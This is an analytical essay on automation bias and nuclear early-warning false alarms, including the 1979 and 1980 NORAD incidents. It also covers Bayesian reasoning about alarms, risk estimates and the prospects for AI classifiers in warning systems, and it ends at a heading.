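# Automation bias and military launch sequences that are hard to stop

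## From a warning to a launch: the stages and the terms

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability warrants instead of checking it. *ChatNC3*, Breaking Defense's account of a January 2025 debate on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command, reports that this tendency has led to fatal accidents in aviation, on the road and in war. It matters especially in military warning systems, where a person may have only minutes to accept or reject what a computer shows. Meanwhile, the forces that would respond are already getting ready, and some of the actions that follow are irreversible. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, but air-defence crews and intelligence analysts face versions of the same problem.

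At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US command in charge of nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC staff telephoned the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that assesses such warnings, but NORAD had no sign of a launch. By then the bomber crews were in their aircraft. SAC had ordered them to start their engines less than two minutes after the first display, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). No missile was in the air, and *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) to the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributes the false warning to a faulty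 chip.

### The six stages

A nuclear launch in response to a warning has six stages, and somebody or something can stop the sequence at each of them.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Heat from a rocket motor; radar echoes | Sensor data | Sensor settings; operators at the sensor site |
| Machine assessment | Sensor data | A display of how many missiles, of what type, heading where | Error checks in the software and the communication lines |
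| Human assessment | Displays; calls to the sensor sites | A judgement that a threat exists or does not | Duty officers; the NORAD commander |
| Decision | That judgement and a set of response options | A launch order, or none | The president or other national leader |
| Transmission | The leader's order | An order that launch crews can authenticate | Officers who find the order invalid; a cancelling order that arrives in time |
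| Launch | The authenticated order | A missile in flight or a bomber under way | The crew, up to its last action; for a bomber, a recall order |

The satellites, radars and computers of the first two stages make up the early-warning system. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars track the missile some minutes later. Because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off a similar glow, engineers must make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the system with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem. The radars provide a cross-check on the satellites, following a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor using different physical signals should confirm an attack warning before anyone relies on it.

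Errors can also enter after the sensors have worked correctly. In June 1980 the satellites, the radars and the computer that analysed their data were all working. A faulty chip in the unit that turned the results into messages for other command posts put false missile counts in messages that should have contained zeros. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they showed no missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out. SAC and the Pentagon could catch the error because they also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest radar watching for submarine-launched missiles. They received data from the radars that watched for intercontinental missiles only through NORAD.

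In the United States, the fourth stage belongs to the president alone. Retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a leader might have days or weeks to deliberate in one crisis and a few minutes in another. According to Breaking Defense, there is no launch button; the president gives the order verbally, and it passes down a hierarchy of officers.

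The response, however, begins before the fourth stage. Bombers on the ground are easy targets, so SAC started their engines while officers were still working out what the display meant. Brown told Carter that SAC did this even with data it knew to be ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent. Many further steps, all under senior civilian and military control, lay between a running engine and an attack mission. That is a fair defence of starting the engines, but it depends on those further steps staying separate from the first.

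### The terms

An officer shows automation bias if he sees two hundred missiles on a screen and reports an attack without checking whether any satellite or radar has detected one. In the Breaking Defense debate, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped set its policy on autonomous weapons, described how the habit might form. A warning system might perform so well throughout peacetime that its users stop questioning it, and then have to operate in a crisis under conditions that are new to it.

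Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, which means rejecting machine advice that one should have followed. After a month of false alarms (warnings of attacks that are not happening), the same officer might dismiss a real warning. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause people to ignore a true one. Hart and Goldwater raised the related question of whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that arrived behind a burst of stray data. Any remedy for automation bias that only teaches people to distrust the screen will encourage algorithm aversion.

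Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads land. US officials usually call it "launch under attack". A president might order missiles out of their silos while the incoming warheads are still ten minutes away, because the silos may not survive the attack. The president would have to act on what sensors and computers show, since nothing would have exploded yet.

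The decision window is the time available for a decision, which is the missile's flight time minus the time taken by detection, assessment and transmission. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive, so if the other stages take twenty, the window is ten minutes. A missile launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

The point of no return is the step after which no available order or action can prevent the effect. For a ballistic missile it comes at launch or just before, whereas a bomber crew can still turn back after hours in the air.

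Two further terms describe a person's role in controlling a machine. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, as when a missile stays in its silo until the crew turn their keys. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person intervenes, as when an air-defence battery in automatic mode fires at an incoming object unless its operator stops it. An operator who does nothing, whether from confusion or from trust in the machine, therefore delays action in the first arrangement and allows it in the second.

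### Warning conferences around 1980

When a detection was doubtful, four US command posts conferred: NORAD, SAC, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. The conferences had three ascending levels, and the level reached is a rough measure of how far a Cold War false alarm got.

The lowest level was the missile display conference, which brought together the duty officers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened the conference, then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and another 78 that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. In the first half of 1980 the figures were 2,159 and 69.

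If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, the next level was the threat assessment conference. It drew in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it also directed the first measures to help forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater listed four for 1979 and 1980, against those 147 evaluations at the lower level:

- On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of low orbit and generated a false launch report.
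- On 9 November 1979 simulated data got into NORAD's live computer system and looked like a mass attack.
- On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise.
- On 3 June 1980 the chip failed.

Only the March case involved actual missiles. They were launched from near the Kuril Islands, and Odom (1980) told the White House the next morning, in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, that launches from that area were not unusual. The level was raised because the "fan" of one missile, the area its track might lead to, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had worked properly, and the doubt was about where the missile was going.

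The highest level, the missile attack conference, would have brought in all senior personnel, including the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

The level of a conference does not always show what people believed. On 3 June the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference after every command post had concluded that the data were wrong. He wanted to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack.

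### Believing an error and being unable to stop

The standard routine for that conference included getting the Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft from which commanders could direct forces after losing their headquarters, ready for takeoff. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the aircraft took off anyway. (Brown's memorandum mentions the order to launch before NORAD's assessment, while Hart and Goldwater place the takeoff after it. Both accounts can be true if the crew were already under way when the all-clear came.) By takeoff, nobody in the chain believed in the attack, but the response continued because one procedure had set off another. The officers had noticed that no sensor showed a missile, that the numbers on the displays followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and that different command posts were seeing different numbers.

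So a response can continue even after everyone involved knows it started from an error. This case was harmless because it involved one aircraft that could land again, but this kind of failure is different from automation bias and calls for different remedies.

Conversely, someone can take a false warning seriously without any launch being ordered. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a night-time call on 9 November 1979 saying that NORAD was reporting a Soviet missile attack. He was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. He seems to have taken it seriously, which was reasonable given what he had heard. But nobody had ordered a launch, and a correction was enough to end the matter.

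A false warning leads to disaster only if people discover the error slowly and the response becomes impossible to halt early. Suppose somebody discovers the error *e* minutes after the first warning, and the last chance to halt the response comes at *p* minutes. The error causes irreversible harm only if *e* is greater than *p*. Automation bias raises *e*, because people who trust a display look for contrary evidence late or not at all. Automatic procedures and slow communications lower *p*. To take invented numbers, an officer who believes a false display for eight minutes can still halt the response if *p* is fifteen, but not if *p* is five. Even when *p* is five, an officer who discovers the error in two minutes can halt the response in time.

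In June 1980 *e* was a few minutes, and *p* would have come only after a presidential decision that nobody had requested. Given those facts, Hart and Goldwater seem right that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but they were less comfortable with the procedures. Until then, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed first. The old instruction required him to act on the display, so the bombers would have started their engines whether or not he believed the warning.

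### Automation and AI in nuclear command by late 2026

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures and communications through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. Its automation is decades old. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's US early-warning systems as semi-automated technology that detects and tracks possible launches, with human operators interpreting the result. That description would also have fitted the systems of 1980.

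Accounts differ on whether AI is already part of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that thirty specialists and officials who met in February 2025 broadly agreed that it is, mainly in early warning and signals processing. Seven months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI. The Federation's summary includes "classic" AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people, such as those that merge data from several command centres for early warning, while Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer systems that learn from data. But definitions do not explain all of the conflict, because Shanahan himself quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US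 Strategic Command (SAC's successor), telling the Senate in March 2025 that his command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making".

The publicly known projects belong to the second and third stages, machine and human assessment. Agahi cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Agahi also cites a Pentagon plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued for such tools in the Breaking Defense debate, said that faster analysis of an incoming attack leaves the president more time to choose. Scharre replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train the tools on.

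None of this seems to be moving very fast in the United States. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, Isabelle Williams put more weight on a less direct route. AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision-support systems, which recommend a judgement or action to a person who formally decides. Shanahan also fears this route, because leaders may not know that AI has shaped the assessments they receive. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs of deeper integration in the United States and China, according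 to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

No state has acknowledged letting a machine decide to launch. The closest case is the Soviet Perimeter system, which automated parts of retaliation. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements in favour of human control.

The public record is thin. The Federation's findings come from one day of unclassified discussion, and it could not establish whether generative AI is in use anywhere in nuclear command. Most of the other accounts come from outside analysts and former officials. Pranay Vaddi, a former official who handled arms control on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that how AI is entering each country's military is "obviously a well-kept secret". Hart and Goldwater published a count of warning conferences for 1979, with the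 causes of the serious ones, but none of these writers can offer the same for a recent year. The belief that no machine holds the launch decision therefore rests largely on what governments say about their own systems, which outsiders cannot check.

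## How much a single missile warning should count

Most alarms for a very rare event are false, even when the sensor is good. A missile-warning sensor can err at any time, while attacks almost never come, so even a few errors outnumber the real detections. An officer looking at an alarm therefore needs to know both how reliable the sensor is and how likely an attack was before the alarm went off.

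Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, where a chance of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of an alarm during an attack divided by the chance of an alarm when there is no attack.

In an invented example, the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 1,000,000. The sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about every fourteen months. The likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, which is 9,900. Multiplying odds of 1 to 1,000,000 by 9,900 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so a warning has about a 1% chance of being real. In a million hours (114 years), there would be about one attack and a hundred false alarms, which gives the same answer.

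Changing the assumptions, still with invented numbers, changes the answer a great deal.

| Situation | Chance of attack before any alarm | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,900 | about 1% |
| Alarms from two fully independent sensors | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,900 × 9,900 | about 99% |
| Two alarms, but the second sensor repeats the first one's error 10% of the time | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9,900 × 9.9 | about 9% |
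| One alarm during a crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 9,900 | about 91% |

### Setting the threshold

A sensor measures something, such as heat, and engineers decide how much of it should set off an alarm. In 1980, US satellites compared each infrared signature with those of earlier Soviet launches, according to Hart and Goldwater. If engineers accept a looser match, the system misses fewer attacks but gives more false alarms.

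Suppose a looser setting catches 99.9% of attacks but gives one false alarm every 1,000 hours. The chance that a single alarm signals a real attack is then 0.1% instead of 1%. A strict setting might miss one attack in ten but give only one false alarm every million hours, which would raise that chance to 47%.

In her 1985 thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, US Navy lieutenant Marsh argued that nobody can reduce the chance of a false alarm without raising the chance of missing a real attack, or the reverse. This is true of a given sensor with given data, but better data can reduce both errors, which is the reason to build a second sensor.

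The right setting also depends on what people will do when the alarm sounds, so starting bomber engines and launching missiles need different thresholds. An action is worth taking if the odds of an attack exceed the harm from acting on a false alarm divided by the harm from failing to act on a real one. Starting bomber engines does little harm and might save the bombers, so a 1% chance of an attack could be enough. This is probably the best defence of what SAC did in June 1980. Launching missiles at every alarm with a 1% chance of being real would start a nuclear war by mistake 99 times out of 100.

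### What a second sensor adds

In the table, a second independent alarm raises the chance of a real attack from 1% to 99%. Dual phenomenology relies on this arithmetic. Reflected sunlight may resemble a rocket motor in an infrared satellite's data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. In a 1987 analysis summarised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, argued that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they share a way of failing.

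If the second sensor repeats the first one's error 10% of the time, its likelihood ratio drops from 9,900 to 9.9, because a second alarm is then fairly common even when there is no attack. Even if it repeats the error only 1% of the time, two alarms leave the chance of an attack at about 49%. At that point, making either sensor more accurate on its own hardly helps, so engineers need to find out what the two have in common that makes them fail together.

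When warning sensors share a component, it is usually a computer or a message link. A satellite and a radar may be thousands of miles apart and detect missiles in different ways, yet one computer may process data from both and one line may carry the results to a command post. The errors of November 1979, caused by simulated data, and June 1980, caused by a bad chip, both entered the system downstream of the sensors. In 1979 officers bypassed the shared computer by checking the raw satellite data and calling the radar sites, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes.

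Shared faults can also make the number of missiles reported a less reliable guide to whether an attack is real. Marsh argued that a mass launch is easier to recognise as a real attack than a single missile. This helps to rule out natural phenomena, since sunlight will rarely imitate hundreds of missiles in a plausible pattern, but it doesn't help to rule out a simulation of a mass attack, which is designed to look real.

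Running different software at each command post might help, since two programs are less likely to make the same mistake. But the programs can also interpret the same data differently. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, listed as one of the system's problems that NORAD's computers did not process data in the same way as those of other commands.

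The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If a sensor that catches 99% of attacks stays silent when an attack should be detectable, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100. Even in the crisis case, a silent second sensor would lower the chance of an attack from 91% to about 9%. A quick call to a radar site can therefore be very useful, provided the missile would already be within the radar's view.

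Dual phenomenology takes time, which makes it least practical against the attacks that arrive fastest. In Marsh's model of an attack from a submarine, the missile lands 12 minutes after launch, and a second type of sensor confirms the attack after 5.5 to 9.5 minutes. NORAD's assessment takes another half a minute and carrying out a launch order takes three minutes, so the president has at most three minutes to decide and may have none. For intercontinental missiles, the same calculation leaves 17 to 21 minutes.

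### The same alarm in a crisis

During a crisis, the chance of an attack in a given hour might be 1 in 1,000. One alarm from the same sensor then means a 91% chance of a real attack. The officer is right to take the alarm more seriously than in a quiet month, because the enemy is more likely to attack.

Nobody can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such probabilities may be fuzzy because the evidence for them is so thin. Suppose officials judge the sensor's reliability correctly but overestimate how likely the enemy is to attack, putting the chance at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000. After the alarm, they will put the chance of attack at 91% when the correct figure is 9%.

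Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, found that during the Cold War NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning the current assessment of how likely an attack was. Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, strategic intelligence might already supply one of the two, so a false alarm from one type of sensor could be enough. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's warning about this rule and his finding that NORAD was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

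Intelligence should be counted as part of the odds of an attack before the alarm, not as another sensor. Counting it as a sensor does little harm if the crisis has made an attack a thousand times likelier, because the true probability of an attack after the alarm is then 91%, close to the 99% that two independent sensors would give. But if the crisis has made an attack only ten times likelier, the true probability is 9%, and the rule still produces a high-confidence warning.

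### What the official counts show

Hart and Goldwater counted thousands of routine conferences in 1979 and 1980, but only four at the second level. Every routine conference followed either a sensor detecting a real physical event or a change to the sensors themselves. Computer and communications faults were far rarer. NORAD spokesmen estimated perhaps two or three a year, although nobody had kept records before June 1980.

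Yet two of the four second-level conferences began with false data inside the computers or message equipment. Four is a tiny sample, but there is good reason to expect such errors to get that far. Comparing satellite and radar data catches the satellite's mistakes, but it misses errors that enter after the data are combined, unless somebody goes back to the sensors.

Barrett and colleagues give a longer series, covering 1977 to 1983. Their annual totals for display conferences range from 43 to 255 and add up to 999. The series seems to leave out the routine conferences, because one of the totals, 78, matches Hart and Goldwater's figure for evaluations of possible threats in 1979. There were six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years and none in the other four. About one evaluation in 170 therefore reached the second level, and none reached the third.

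An increase in the count does not necessarily mean that the danger increased. Marsh gave three other explanations: new and more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and "revised" criteria for calling a conference. The increase suggests that the criteria were loosened, but she did not say so. The count also depends on what is defined as a false alarm. Marsh wrote in March 1985 that there had been no false alarms since 1980, but six months later GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped. Marsh was counting only displays of missiles heading for territory the United States defends, which may explain the difference.

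According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. So any present-day estimate has to start from numbers about forty years old.

### Estimates of the chance of war by mistake

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that if both sides were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50% chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. They did not estimate how often crises happen, so this is not a chance per year. Marsh had already objected that earlier work by Sennott and Crissey counted every evaluation of a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve one. Her second objection seems stronger, because that assumption replaces a president's decision with a time limit.

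Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate that decision. They treated false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, then multiplied the rate by the chance that each later safeguard would fail. If the result is *x* mistaken launches a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−*x*). They used ranges instead of single values for most inputs and ran the calculation 10,000 times.

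They assumed that:

- the US alarm counts of 1977–83 still held, and held for Russia as well;
- a crisis on the scale of Cuba in 1962 was most likely to come once in fifty years and would last 13 to 30 days;
- both countries required two types of sensor in calm times but accepted one in a crisis.

Their mean estimate was a 2% chance of inadvertent war each year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%. (These are the figures in the June 2013 preprint, which carries a note that the published article differs significantly.)

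The least certain input is the chance that a leader who receives a false warning at the highest level will launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler had no past cases from a crisis, so their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm times they had one case, the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and their formula gives an average of one third.

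Those averages are what the method gives when there is almost no data, so they are very weak evidence about presidents. If the real chance in calm times were 1 in 100, that part of the estimate would shrink by a factor of about thirty. Barrett and colleagues also note that they left out many ways for the system to fail, which biases the estimate downward. They advise readers to put more weight on the ranges and trends than on any one value.

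History does not narrow the estimate much. By their calculation, thirty-seven years without such a war justifies rejecting only annual estimates above about 8%. They also note that Martin Hellman had put the failure rate of deterrence at about 1% a year. His agreement with their estimate is weak support, because he was estimating nuclear war from all causes and they had borrowed his figures for how often crises occur.

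The model is more useful for showing why time matters, because that comparison does not depend on guessing what a president would do. Barrett and colleagues assumed that officers resolve a first-level alarm in about 3.5 minutes on average, with a long tail of slower cases. With their central values for a US launch based on warning from one type of sensor, about 0.3% of alarms about intercontinental missiles would still be unresolved when time ran out. For submarine-launched missiles, where the window is 3.25 minutes, the figure is about 40%.

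### What a machine-learning classifier changes

A machine-learning classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories. Scharre is right that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train one on, but this affects some tasks much more than others. Developers have plenty of examples for teaching a classifier to tell whether a patch of heat is a rocket motor, because states test missiles and launch satellites, and warning sensors pick up thousands of harmless events a year. They have no real examples for teaching it to tell whether a launch is the start of an attack, so they would have to simulate them, and the simulations would contain the developers' guesses about how an enemy would attack.

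This makes the classifier's stated confidence hard to interpret. A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the cases it scores at 90%, nine in ten are what it predicted. No one can check that for attacks. The mix of training examples also affects the score. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it then scores a new event at 99%. That score is based on a starting chance of attack of one half. With a real starting chance of 1 in 1,000,000, the same evidence puts the chance of attack at about 1 in 10,000. An officer who takes the "99%" on the screen literally overestimates the chance of attack by a factor of about ten thousand, even though the program is working as its developers intended.

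Developers can at least measure false alarms, but doing so takes years. To be 95% confident that a system gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, they would need to run it for about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, without any. Most of those hours would be peaceful, so the result may not hold in a crisis, when there may be jamming, dispersing forces and unusual flights. Classifiers can report high confidence even on inputs quite unlike their training data. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) noted, in discussing China's plans, that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system. This is probably also true of new software in an old system.

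There is still a serious case for AI warning. A classifier that separates rocket motors from other heat sources better than the old software would reduce both misses and false alarms, which adjusting the threshold cannot do. It could also combine more kinds of evidence than a duty officer has time to look at. In the case where two linked sensors left the chance of an attack at 9%, confirmation from a third source with independent errors and a modest likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to 91%. If the third source detected nothing, the chance could fall sharply.

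Resolving alarms faster would also help, as Mineiro argued. If software halved the average time needed to resolve an alarm, the share of submarine alarms still unresolved at 3.25 minutes would fall from 40% to about 16% under Barrett and colleagues' formula. A program could take seconds to do much of the checking that officers did in June 1980.

These gains depend on the sensors making independent errors. If one program combines five sensors' readings into a single score, a fault in that program could make the sensors appear to agree. An officer who sees only the score has one source of evidence, however many sensors went into it. If he can also see the raw feeds, he can check whether they support the score.

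## Nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995 and what stopped them

No state has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. The main evidence about why comes from five alarms between 1960 and 1995, three in the US warning system and two in the Soviet and later Russian one. In most of them, part of the military response started before anyone had assessed the warning, and people then rejected the warning as false within minutes. Later accounts of several alarms include details that the documents do not support.

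### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960 the new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the moon and reported a Soviet missile attack. The radar calculated an object's distance from the time a pulse took to return, and its computer treated every echo as coming from a recent pulse. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than an echo from a missile, so the computer matched it with a later pulse and put the moon much closer than it was.

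People quickly understood the report was false, according to the National Security Archive, which published part of a once-secret history of US warning systems. In more dramatic popular retellings, the computer reports an attack with 99.9% certainty, NORAD goes on high alert, and its Canadian deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asks where Nikita Khrushchev is. The Soviet leader was in New York for a session of the United Nations.

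If Slemon did ask where Khrushchev was, he was using evidence independent of the radar. A Soviet attack was much less likely while Khrushchev was in one of the target cities, so even an alarm reported with high confidence was less credible. But the timing of Khrushchev's trip was a coincidence, and the radar could have picked up the moon while he was at home.

By March 1978 the official record of false alarms looked reassuring. *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978) gives Brown's answer about false alarms to Carter, who had raised questions while visiting the Pentagon's command center. Brown counted seven since 1960, the latest in December 1976, and said NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning each time. The count evidently covers only the more serious cases, since NORAD was evaluating dozens of possible threats a year.

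### Test data in the live system, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to documents the National Security Archive published in 2020. NORAD was testing its new computers, and a simulated attack from the test had got into the live warning display, which automatically sent it to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

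In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Brown's explanation for Carter to read. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and that they were right to begin the alert procedures. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president or the defense secretary aboard.

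Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed from their direct sensor feeds within sixty seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them saw nothing. In less than six minutes the conference had judged the threat false. (A headline on the 2020 posting has NORAD concluding after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That contradicts Brown's account and may be a garbled version of the opposite finding.)

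The common claim, repeated by Kimball (2019), that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert needs correcting. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert. He had an interest in sounding calm, but he was writing within two weeks of the event to a president who could check his account.

After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

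NORAD had seen the risk of testing on its live computers. Its briefers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test system but the request had failed for lack of funds. NORAD got one after the alarm, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts the cost at $16 million.

### The faulty component, May and June 1980

On 28 May 1980, a Strategic Air Command screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, a screen at the alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Brown reported this to Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June. The figures vanished too quickly for anyone to start an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

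Six days later the fault came back and lasted half an hour. The missile counts kept changing, and displays at different command posts could show different attacks at the same time.

| Minutes after the first display | What happened on 3 June |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3–4 | NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything; SAC's screen cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed aboard |
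| 6 | SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14–15 | The Pentagon called a missile display conference; NORAD judged the data false |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed |
| 24 | The Pentagon raised the call to a threat assessment conference |
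| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 29 | NORAD gave its formal answer that there was no attack |
| 32–33 | The Pentagon ended the conference, and SAC ended its alert a minute later |

The times come from Brown's memorandum and a July 1980 NORAD chronology in the National Security Archive's collection. The first few minutes are the least certain. Hart and Goldwater describe SAC's screen clearing and the engines stopping, but Brown mentions neither.

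Brown wrote that the boards displaying the computer's output also displayed signals from the sensors, so the duty officers could see from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The display also showed 220 missiles as having "already impacted", which was even easier to dismiss because the people reading it were alive and their building was still standing.

The length of the incident is harder to explain. NORAD had told SAC at the start that it saw no launches, and it judged the data false fifteen minutes in. Nine minutes after that, the Pentagon duty officer escalated. Hart and Goldwater accept that he did so to close the incident, but escalating was a poor way to tell people that the alarm was false. He could apparently have ended the incident much earlier if his procedures had allowed him to declare the display broken. Hart and Goldwater did wonder, though, whether any checklist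 could cover every scenario.

The chronology also helps explain why accounts differ on whether the Pacific aircraft took off before or after NORAD's all-clear, since NORAD gave more than one. The aircraft took off eleven minutes after NORAD had called the data false and three minutes before its formal answer, and they stayed in the air for several hours.

The crew of the National Emergency Airborne Command Post at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, also began preparing automatically for an emergency takeoff, according to the fact sheet that Carter read on 5 June, a copy of which Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. By the time the aircraft had taxied into position, the submarine missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer told the crew to hold. The fact sheet links this order to the missiles' disappearance, so the aircraft might have taken off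 too if the false figures had stayed up longer.

NORAD changed its software to recognise the error if it happened again. It also kept running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and trace it. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's screen showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. The new software did not immediately catch the error, and about two minutes after the first false figure, SAC's crews were starting their engines again.

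This time the officers contained the alarm faster. The Pentagon called a display conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and the conference ended about two minutes later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written the same day, records that the call stayed below the threat assessment level and that the emergency command post did not move. (GAO's 1981 report lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June, which is probably a mistake.)

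SAC's alert, however, lasted seventeen minutes, about thirteen of them after the conference had ended. Starting engines was a reasonable precaution on 3 June, but the second alert is hard to defend because by 6 June everyone knew that the system was reporting false attacks, and SAC had the same direct sensor data as before. SAC had not yet changed its duty officer's standing instructions.

NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which lacked some of the displays used to assess an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a telephone line permanently open so an officer at one post could immediately tell the others that a display was false.

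The newspapers blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD had chosen to check its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, so one faulty component that turned zeros into 2s could produce a false attack report. Stray 2s could easily produce missile counts of 200, 220 or 2,020, but they don't obviously explain the count of 9,000 on 28 May. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark in the margin. Hart and Goldwater reported in October that engineers had nevertheless concluded that the chip was the cause.

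### The date of Brzezinski's call

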